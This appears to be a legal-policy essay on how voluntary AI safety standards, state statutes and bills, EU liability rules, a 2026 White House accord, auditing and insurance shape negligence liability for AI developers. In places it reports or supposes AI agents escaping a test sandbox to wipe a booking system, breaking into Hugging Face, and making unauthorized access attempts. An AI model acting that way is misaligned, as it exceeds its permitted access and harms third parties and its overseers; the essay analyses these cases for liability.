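California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it does not require developers to adopt any outside standard. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to disclose how they "handle" such standards, according to Fryc. He reads California's law as requiring a developer to disclose whether and how far it uses them, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it uses very few.

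Disclosure can still lead to an obligation, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer writes that it tests every model according to a particular NIST document, California can enforce that commitment. If it writes only that NIST's work "informs" its approach, California has little to enforce. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, even though precise wording would tell the public more.

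The disclosures may also help plaintiffs prove custom. If most large AI developers publicly disclose that they follow the same testing standard, a plaintiff suing a developer that does not follow it will have much less to prove.

### The 2026 safe harbor bills

Several bills introduced in 2026 would have made voluntary standards the upper limit on the care required in private lawsuits. The strongest, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. People who suffered critical harm could not then have recovered damages by proving ordinary negligence.

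The Illinois bill would also have counted a developer as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. An Illinois resident's right to compensation could then have depended on rules that Illinois had no part in writing. The condition in the official synopsis is only that the developer "agrees to be bound", so a developer that broke its promise might have argued that it still qualified. The Senate sent the bill back to its Committee on Assignments on May 22, 2026, the last action on record.

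Fryc groups four other bills together: SB 3502 and SB 3590 in Illinois, HB 712 in Maryland and H 792 in Vermont. They offer protection from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and give the attorney general a data sheet. The data sheet would cover the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

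As Fryc describes them, the bills do not identify whose best practices count. The parties would have to argue about that in court, and a regulator's interim guidance would be an obvious document for the developer to cite. If the court accepted it, advice that the regulator expected to revise could defeat an injured person's claim.

The protection in the Illinois bills came with new liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* (2026), a deployer that materially and substantially changed a product could be liable as if it were the developer. SB 3590 would authorize product liability actions over AI, according to Chambers's legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). A safe harbor is easier to defend when paired with new liability than in SB 3444, because injured people would gain something in exchange.

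Chambers reports that both Illinois bills were still active in spring 2026, after a related House bill stalled. FastDemocracy's *SB 3502* (2026) records no vote by either chamber through April 14. The Maryland and Vermont bills were pending when Fryc surveyed them. Both legislatures have since ended their 2026 sessions, so sponsors would have to reintroduce either bill if it did not pass.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

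California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a strong safe harbor. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If one of them had certified a system before it caused harm, the defendant would have had an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

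The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in its bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), that the bill set "a ceiling" on safety. The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards.

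Supporters replied that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep the standards up to date. That is a good reason to use expert standards, but it does not justify making the injured person bear the loss when the experts are wrong. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, pointed out that companies could already argue in court that following good standards satisfied their duty of care.

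At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption covered only developers, so the company operating the self-driving cars would have lost its protection. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so one credible expert might have been enough. ALEC's model act, by comparison, requires clear and convincing evidence.

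By January 2026 the presumption had also disappeared. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) does not list it among the bill's provisions, though the cost estimate still mentions one. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

That summer's version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether these would be advisory or would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). McNerney accepted several committee amendments, including one that limited the weight of an audit in court. Another required the commission to review its standards "regularly" instead of "at least annually", so that it would not be in a "constant state of review".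 The workload concern was reasonable, but without a deadline the commission could much more easily leave an old standard in place.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission, presumption or affirmative defense. It directs California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, but does not require developers to hire one.

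The liability shield therefore did not survive, leaving a rule of evidence for lawsuits over harm from AI. The fact that an auditor performed an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Most American courts would have decided much the same in a negligence case anyway. The rule helps a developer slightly, because a judge can hardly exclude the audit as irrelevant. It could also help a plaintiff, especially if the auditor had warned about the flaw that caused the harm.

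The act also does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". A plaintiff therefore should not be able to treat noncompliance as negligence per se, but could still offer it as evidence of carelessness.

It is unclear which standards the evidence clause covers. The earlier draft would have had a commission write standards for AI systems and publish the date of each one's latest revision. Under the final act, the agency mainly writes criteria for auditors, taking existing standards into account. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney gives January 1 as the act's effective date, a year before the agency's deadline. For some time, a developer may have no officially identified standard to cite.

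### Registering auditors before there are auditing standards

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other technology groups opposed AB 1405. They argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to work under clear standards that would let companies and courts rely on audit reports.

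The groups were probably right about the state of the profession, but a registry with rules of conduct is one way to start fixing it. Their point about procedures is harder to answer, because an auditor can be honest and independent and still have no accepted method for deciding whether a model is safe. Jurors who hear that a state-registered auditor approved the system may not realize this.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that the governor signed a law in July that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis. AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent of the standards that financial auditors have had for decades. If someone challenges an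 audit in court, the judge will need a text to define those words. The first detailed guidance on auditing AI safety cases could become that text, even if its issuer meant it as a draft.

### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. As under American strict liability, an injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

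Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it did not comply with "mandatory product safety requirements" meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Suppose the law required a warehouse robot to stop if it lost its camera signal, and a robot without that feature ran into a visitor. The visitor would have to prove that the feature was missing, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the robot was not defective. If only voluntary guidance recommended the feature, the presumption would not apply, though the visitor could still use the guidance as evidence.

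This presumption resembles negligence per se and is similarly limited in the kinds of harm it covers, but it gives the defendant more opportunity to respond. A manufacturer that complies does not get a corresponding presumption that its product was safe. It has a defense if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, but not if it resulted from following voluntary advice.

The directive also addresses products that change after sale. A court normally considers what people could expect of the product when it went on the market. If the manufacturer kept control afterwards, for example through software updates, the court considers what people could expect when that control ended. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control for as long as the service lasts.

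The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Under the AI Act, developers may rely on it to show the European Commission that they have met their legal obligations "until a harmonised standard is published". European standards bodies write harmonized standards, and complying with one creates a presumption that the developer has met the obligations it covers. Following the code does not create that presumption. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonized standard must show that it complied by other adequate means, much like a British firm that departs from an approved code. These provisions do not require a civil court to treat the code as the standard of care. The code's interim role has no fixed end date, so if the standards bodies are slow, the code could keep that role for many years, as the American auditing standards did.

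### Which version each law uses

Colorado's statute refers to the "latest version" of NIST's guidance and Texas's to the "most recent version", so neither is tied to one edition. Neither has a transition period like the year Ohio allows, so a Texas company could in principle fall behind on the day NIST publishes a new profile. The word "substantially" should give it some time to adapt. Automatic updating also lets a federal agency change the effect of a state law, and a new edition might be weaker than the old one.

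Texas also accepts other recognized frameworks, and it is unclear whether "most recent version" applies to them. If NIST removed a bad recommendation from its profile, a company could look for another framework that still contained it. Having a choice of frameworks protects companies from having to follow a single outdated text, but it could also help them keep using outdated advice as a defense.

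| Law or bill | Text it refers to | Version | Floor or ceiling | Who may invoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced before it took effect) | NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework | Latest version of NIST's | Floor for deployers' programs; partial ceiling through the defense | Attorney general for the duty; defendants for the presumption and defense |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | None | Neither | Attorney general enforces its own requirements |
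| Texas, chapter 552 | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework | Most recent version of NIST's | Ceiling, if the company discovers the violation | Defendants in suits by the attorney general |
| California SB 53 | National and international standards, industry best practices | Not specified | Neither; disclosure only | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar outside standards | Not specified | Neither; disclosure only | State authorities |
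| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | EU requirements or a federal agreement, as alternatives to its own conditions | Not specified | Ceiling, except for intentional or reckless harm | Frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 (bills) | Industry best practices and outside standards | Not specified | Ceiling | Developers and deployers in product liability suits |
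| Illinois frontier AI law | Generally accepted auditing standards | Not specified | Floor for auditors | State authorities |
| California SB 813 | Standards identified under the act | Not specified | Neither; evidence only | Either side in a suit over harm from AI |
| California AB 1405 | The state's standards for registered auditors | Not specified | Floor for registered auditors | State authorities |
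| EU Product Liability Directive | Mandatory safety requirements | Generally those in force when the product left the manufacturer's control | Floor, which the manufacturer can rebut | Injured people |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI code | Current code, until a harmonized standard replaces it | Neither; one way to show compliance | Developers, before the European Commission |

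## Frontier AI commitments before courts, auditors and insurers

State legislators have written voluntary standards into AI statutes, but the main federal text on frontier AI safety is a two-page agreement between President Trump and six companies. Although the agreement creates no legal duties, a plaintiff, an auditor or an insurer could still use it, along with the safety frameworks that developers publish.

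### The White House accord and its dates

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

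The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its signatories plainly expect to add to it, though nobody labeled it interim. Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it.

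The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

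A company that uses all the time allowed will therefore hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Lawyers can read the accord, but Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that the administration was not publishing its framework for this vetting and that smaller AI developers were unhappy about it. In September, a coalition was still asking for the framework's release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

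A private rulebook is unlikely to become industry custom, because developers cannot follow a text they have never seen. But a plaintiff who obtained the rulebook before trial could still use it against a developer that had a copy. If it described the danger that caused the accident, the developer could hardly deny knowing about that danger.

### A broken promise as evidence

Suppose that in February 2027 the internal safety team at one of the six companies reports that a supposedly sealed test environment can reach the internet. Nobody fixes it. In March an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on its own, gets out during a test and wipes a hotel chain's booking system.

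The hotel chain could offer the accord as evidence that leading developers regard internal checks and prompt repairs as ordinary care. The developer would object that the accord is voluntary, but the South Carolina Supreme Court allowed voluntary playground guidelines into evidence. A developer that signed the accord has a weaker objection than the school district in that case, which had never adopted the guidelines.

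The accord would help a plaintiff much less if the team, the auditor and the board committee had all done their work and missed the flaw, because it calls for an audit but not for any particular test. The developer could then cite the accord in its defense, as proof that it had taken every step the leading companies promised. Jurors might find that persuasive without realizing how little the steps specify.

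The two sides could also argue about the deadlines. If the accident happened on December 20, 2026, a developer without an auditor could point out that it still had 11 days to hire one. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, the hotel chain could answer that outside testing was already available and affordable, so a careful developer would not have waited.

A company's own safety framework is often more useful to a plaintiff because it is more specific. Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, writes in *Negligence & AI* that, without a federal standard, plaintiffs may turn to a company's internal policies and public statements instead. They can recast a statement meant to signal good practice as a "self-imposed duty" that the company failed to meet. Och cites no case in which this has worked.

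In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its Preparedness Framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, then pointed to a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding whether a model had reached such a threshold. If that model later caused harm, a plaintiff would want to know who had been applying the framework. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that other staff had done the work, since a reorganization is not careless in itself.

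The usual defense is that a company's policy may ask for more than the law does. Suppose a framework promises that two outside teams will test every model before release, and the company uses only one. If a reasonably prudent developer would have used only one, the company has broken its own rule without being negligent. Accepting this defense is good policy because companies would promise less if every broken promise counted as negligence. Och advises companies to keep their AI policies "realistic", without telling them to avoid such policies. A cautious lawyer could easily take this advice as a reason to remove the second team from the framework.

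The defense is right about the standard of care, but a plaintiff can use the framework to prove other things. The promise of a second team suggests the company knew one team might miss something and thought hiring another was practical. Clarence Morris made a similar argument about firms that fall below their industry's custom. The company would have to explain why it changed its mind, and being in a hurry is not a good explanation. The plaintiff would still have to show that the second team would probably have found the flaw.

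California's SB 53 adds to the risk for large developers by requiring them to comply with their own frameworks. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that skipped the second team had broken a safety statute and was negligent per se. The court would first have to decide whether the legislature meant SB 53 to protect people like the plaintiff from that type of accident, which is doubtful when the accident involves a hotel's booking system. If the court accepted the argument, the jury normally could not consider whether the promise went beyond reasonable care. The developer would then find it harder to defend a departure from its own framework than a departure from official guidance.

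Internal messages could hurt a developer more than either document, because a juror can understand an ignored warning without knowing the industry standard. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

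### Whether courts already use NIST's AI framework

Fryc writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. The playground and cruise ship cases do not support this claim, and his other citations give it little support. All but one of the court decisions he cites are older than NIST's AI framework, so those courts could not have used it.

The exception is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an October 2025 federal decision in a suit over a chatbot. Fryc cites it to show that plaintiffs in chatbot cases are arguing that the product was defective, not for any holding about reasonable care. A court can decide a strict liability claim without ruling on reasonable care. Och expects plaintiffs to combine negligence with product liability and other claims, so chatbot suits could eventually produce rulings on care.

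Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make nearly the same claim as Fryc. They write that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law, and rely on the 1932 tugboat case. But Judge Hand decided for himself what prudence required in that case, rather than applying a voluntary standard. A court that followed his reasoning could treat NIST's framework as good evidence of reasonable care, or find that a developer should have done much more than the framework recommends. Kierans and colleagues also describe the framework as having "potential legal weight", which is more accurate.

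Neither work cites a ruling that measures an AI developer's care against NIST's framework. Courts will probably still admit the framework as evidence, since they have admitted other advisory texts, including an unfinished draft. It is unclear how much weight a judge or jury would give it. The claim that courts already use the framework could also help make that true, because companies that believe it have a reason to adopt the framework, and experts can later testify that careful companies follow it.

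Fryc has better support on punitive damages. When deciding whether companies acted in good faith, courts have looked favorably on those that followed industry standards. But he lists three exceptions, all involving car or tire makers. One manufacturer followed the standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons, another knew about a remaining risk and did not warn people or fix it, and a third knowingly endangered people. These exceptions could matter a good deal to AI developers, whose executives often talk publicly about the risks that remain.

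### The November 2026 complaint

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits describe five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make themselves more capable. By the next day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

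Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own words. The nonprofits quote Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent risk that AI's future will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

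The companies would presumably answer that their safety frameworks and the White House accord are such a plan. The court might then have to consider whether those documents are adequate. But the nonprofits are seeking an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than bringing an ordinary negligence claim, so they could win without a ruling on what reasonable care requires.

An earlier class action over the Hugging Face incident, filed by two of the legal groups behind the November complaint, may not settle the question either. Duball reports that it accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud statute, and that the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

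The evidence in the November complaint could be more useful in a later negligence suit. A defendant is liable only for foreseeable harm, and a company whose chief executive has warned of AI-driven attacks would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. A general warning about the end of humanity is weaker evidence that the company could have foreseen a wiped booking system. The recent incidents the nonprofits list are closer to that kind of harm. They include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

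Executives have also named precautions. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that addressing the risks required "even more prudence", and that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A plaintiff's lawyer would want to read this to a jury. Anthropic could reply that Amodei was describing what the industry should do together, and that a company that slows down alone may just lose ground to less careful rivals. As with the safety frameworks, a company that speaks openly about risk gives plaintiffs more to quote than one that stays quiet.

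The allegation that nobody can reliably control these systems would complicate a negligence case. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate theory if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. If no available safeguard would have stopped the agent, a developer that used every reasonable one was not negligent, and the hotel chain would have to bear its own loss. The chain could still argue that a prudent developer would not have run the agent at all. The jury would then have to weigh the agent's expected benefits against its risks, and neither the accord nor NIST's framework gives it a number to use.

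### Auditors without an audit standard

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord calls for independent audits without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to examine only a narrow part of them and then issues a favorable report. That developer and a competitor that paid for a much more rigorous audit would both have fulfilled their commitments.

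Schellman sells AI audits, as the article discloses. Patrick Sullivan, who makes a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), is a vice president at A-LIGN, which also sells compliance audits. Both firms would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, and the summary of Sullivan's article lists protecting careful auditors "from being undercut" among the advantages.

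People who don't sell audits raised the same objection years earlier, which makes it more credible. In 2021, a researcher named Raji proposed an oversight board to certify AI auditors and set standards for their work (Stanford HAI, *Radical Proposal*). *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warned that a "naive move toward AI audits" would repeat the mistakes of audits of companies' social and environmental claims, where conflicts of interest can lower the quality of the work. Some of the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 called for outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing (Fortune, 2023). The 2026 accord does not specify this either.

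Without detailed standards for AI audits, an audit report would be easy to present in court but hard to evaluate. A plaintiff who sues a financial auditor can compare the audit with such standards. A hotel chain that sued an AI auditor would have to prove through experts what a competent audit involves, and the experts might disagree about almost everything. The developer's minimum internal standards could fill part of the gap, but an auditor who checks a developer only against its own rules cannot show that those rules are adequate.

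Accounting firms are acting before there is an official standard. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which the assurance firm EY had published by early November, advises company directors. Desai also describes a new joint product from the accountants' association AICPA and AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as security, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents. Testers repeat these tests every quarter as risks change.

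AIUC-1 could become a popular choice for audits under the accord simply because it already exists. But the accord also covers model behavior during training, including biological and chemical risks, which a certification for agents may do little to address. Using it as general proof of frontier safety would stretch it beyond its scope, much like applying the CDC's opioid thresholds to sickle cell patients.

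### Certificates, exclusions and losses too large to insure

Certification appeals to insurers because it lets them compare applicants without studying every AI system themselves. An insurer could give a certified developer a lower premium or refuse to cover an uncertified one, much as cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication. Developers would then have a practical reason to get certified even if no court had ever considered the certificate.

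With quarterly tests, an insurer would not have to rely on a customer's yes-or-no answer from the previous year, which was part of the problem cyber insurers had with application forms. But the tests would not keep the certification's criteria up to date, so a model could keep passing an outdated test, especially if the policy named a fixed edition of the certification.

An insurer that cannot judge a risk may exclude losses from it. If a developer's policy excluded damage by autonomous agents, its insurer would have no financial reason to ask how the developer contained them, and the hotel chain could collect only what the developer itself could pay. An insurer might restore the cover for developers with a recognized certificate. A developer whose customers insist on insurance would then find it hard to do business without the certificate.

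Insurers may be unable to cover the worst accidents on any terms. The nonprofits' complaint quotes a securities filing that Anthropic amended on November 10, 2026, which refers to "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". As the nonprofits describe it, Anthropic disclosed that the entire insurance industry might not be able to underwrite the risk. This is an unusual disclosure to make to potential shareholders, but it is not a forecast, since companies have good legal reasons to describe risks broadly to investors.

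A limit on insurance also limits the safety measures an insurer has reason to demand. Suppose an accident would cause $1 trillion in damage and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected harm is

$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million a year

A precaution that halves the probability would prevent $50 million of expected harm. If it costs $20 million a year, Geistfeld's test requires it. But if the developer's insurer would pay at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payment is only $100,000 a year, and the precaution would reduce it by $50,000. No insurer would demand a $20 million precaution to save $50,000. A developer could therefore satisfy its insurer and still fall far short of reasonable care, and the gap would be greatest for the disasters that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

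Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the danger. They also cite research finding that insurers and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage safety overall, not by whether they meet the regulatory minimum. This trend is more encouraging than the history of cyber insurance, although nuclear insurers have had decades to learn about a technology that changes much more slowly than AI.

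They suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body certifying compliance. Developers would have a strong reason to seek certification, since without it they would face unlimited liability for a loss that nobody will insure. But the certification standard would act as a ceiling for the largest accidents. If it contained a mistake, injured people would bear all damage above the cap, and certified developers would have little reason to want the mistake corrected.

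## Why firms cluster on a published text, and clauses that let it change

A liability cap for certified AI developers would encourage them to meet the certification standard but not to exceed it. Any published text that affects liability creates a similar incentive, and a simple calculation shows how strong it can be.

### How much testing a developer will pay for

Suppose an AI developer is about to release an agent that could cause a $200 million accident. The developer can choose among five levels of testing. Expected harm is $200 million multiplied by the chance of an accident.

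| Level of testing | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | 9% | $18 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $4 million | 6% | $12 million | $16 million |
| 3 | $6 million | 4% | $8 million | $14 million |
| 4 | $9 million | 3% | $6 million | $15 million |
| 5 | $12 million | 2.5% | $5 million | $17 million |

Level 3 is efficient because cost plus harm is lowest there. Moving to level 4 would cost another $3 million and prevent only $2 million of harm.

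If everyone knows that courts require level 3, a developer at level 2 spends $4 million on testing and expects to pay $12 million in damages. At level 3 it spends $6 million and owes no damages, so it chooses level 3. A developer whose testing cost twice as much would make the same choice, since it would pay $12 million at level 3 and $20 million, including damages, at level 2. Firms with quite different costs therefore cluster at a clear standard.

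Real standards are seldom this clear. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled a firm that must choose its level of care before it knows where a court will set the standard. Suppose the developer thinks a court would certainly hold it liable after an accident at level 1, and that the chance of liability falls to 90 percent at level 2, 50 percent at level 3, 10 percent at level 4 and zero at level 5. Level 3 now costs $6 million plus half of $8 million, or $10 million. Level 4 costs $9.6 million, so the developer chooses it and tests more than is efficient.

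Uncertainty can also make a firm less careful. If injured people seldom sue or can't prove what happened, the five chances might be 50, 20, 10, 5 and zero percent. Level 2 then becomes the cheapest choice.

The next table gives the developer's testing cost plus its expected damages, in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in bold. In the last column, a safe harbor protects any developer that reaches level 2.

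| Level | Clear standard at level 3 | Uncertain standard | Uncertain standard, few successful suits | Safe harbor at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 14.8 | **6.4** | **4** |
| 3 | **6** | 10 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | **9.6** | 9.3 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The safe harbor saves the developer $2 million compared with the clear standard, but raises expected harm by $4 million, all of which falls on injured people. A safe harbor at level 3 would have worked as well as the clear standard, so the legislature's mistake was the level it chose. Interim guidance is especially likely to set the wrong level.

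Calfee and Craswell's general condition explains why uncertainty can push firms either way. Let *x* be the amount of risk a firm takes, *L*(*x*) the expected harm and *F*(*x*) the probability that a court would hold the firm liable. *F*′ and *L*′ are the rates at which these rise as the firm takes more risk. At the efficient level *x*\*, the firm will want to be even more careful if

*F*′(*x*\*) × *L*(*x*\*) > [1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *L*′(*x*\*)

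The left side is what the firm gains because extra care makes liability less likely. The right side is the part of the prevented harm that the firm might never have paid for anyway. Firms can overcomply even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. This depends on liability being expensive for a firm that falls just short of the standard, and Calfee and Craswell show that overcompliance disappears if a negligent firm pays only for the extra harm its shortfall caused. In one version of their model, undercompliance is most likely where proper care would nearly eliminate the risk, as one would want proper care to do for the worst AI accidents.

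### When caution becomes custom

Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes how widespread overcompliance can raise the legal standard of care. A doctor who is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected may order an unnecessary ultrasound in case she is sued. If enough colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes ordinary practice, and a court that defines reasonable care by ordinary practice will require it. A doctor who wants a margin of safety must then order a biopsy as well. Gibson calls this "doctrinal feedback", and his main case study is electronic fetal monitoring.

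If nothing limited this process, Gibson writes, "we would all be wearing bubble wrap and driving two miles per hour". The process occurs only when the law draws on actual practice and practice departs from what the law demands. A fixed speed limit of 55 stays the same even if everyone drives at 70, but a limit that officials reset every day to the average speed would keep rising as long as drivers exceeded it. Courts that consider custom but aren't bound by it fall between these two cases.

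How far feedback goes depends on the price of the next precaution. In the testing example, it stops after one step. Suppose every developer moves to level 4, and courts begin to treat level 4 as they used to treat level 3. The chance of liability is now 90 percent at level 3, 50 percent at level 4 and 10 percent at level 5. A developer's total cost is $13.2 million at level 3, $12 million at level 4 and $12.5 million at level 5, so it stays at level 4. If level 5 testing cost $11 million instead of $12 million, the developer would move up again.

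Published guidance could make the result harder to reverse. A regulator preparing a second edition might survey developers, find them all at level 4, and record that level as good practice without learning that they chose it because they feared lawsuits.

### The cost of using a better method

Custom can also discourage a firm from replacing a standard precaution with a better one. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts' reliance on custom taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy conventional technology.

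Suppose the developer invents a containment method that costs $5 million and leaves a 2 percent chance of an accident. The method costs less than the level 3 tests and halves the expected harm, to $4 million. But a developer that uses the customary level 3 tests pays $6 million and owes nothing after an accident. If a court would hold the inventor liable half the time for departing from custom, the new method would cost it an average of $7 million, including $2 million in expected liability. It will keep the old tests unless the chance of liability is below 25 percent.

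Juries can reject custom, as Judge Hand did in *The T. J. Hooper*. This helps the inventor somewhat, but the inventor has to persuade a jury after the new method has failed to prevent an accident. That freedom also does little for a firm that wants to know in advance what the law requires.

Uncertainty itself can hurt even careful firms. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a firm gets no reward for exceeding a legal requirement by a wide margin, while uncertainty raises its chance of being found in violation. They therefore find it unsurprising that large companies accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. In the testing example, a clear standard at level 4 would cost the developer $9 million, less than the $9.6 million it expects to pay under the uncertain standard. The developer would have a reason to lobby for a clear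 rule even if it required too much testing.

A legislature that wants clarity can give weight to a published text, but then it has to decide what happens when the text changes.

### COVID-19 laws and changing advice

State legislatures had to decide this during the pandemic, when businesses wanted protection from infection lawsuits if they followed official advice, but the advice kept changing. On April 26, 2020, the CDC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued joint interim guidance for meat and poultry plants. The US Department of Labor (2020) called it "vitally important" for employers to follow the guidance. By September, Hardee and Carroll (2020) were warning companies in *Meat Processing COVID Liabilities* that government regulations, orders and guidelines often seemed inconsistent with one another.

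Florida's main provision, *Liability protections for COVID-19-related claims* (2026), gives a business immunity if it made a good faith effort to "substantially comply" with authoritative or controlling government guidance. The plaintiff must prove that the business did not make that effort, and must then prove at least gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. The Oklahoma Statutes (2022) protect conduct that was "in compliance or consistent with" applicable regulations, executive orders or guidance.

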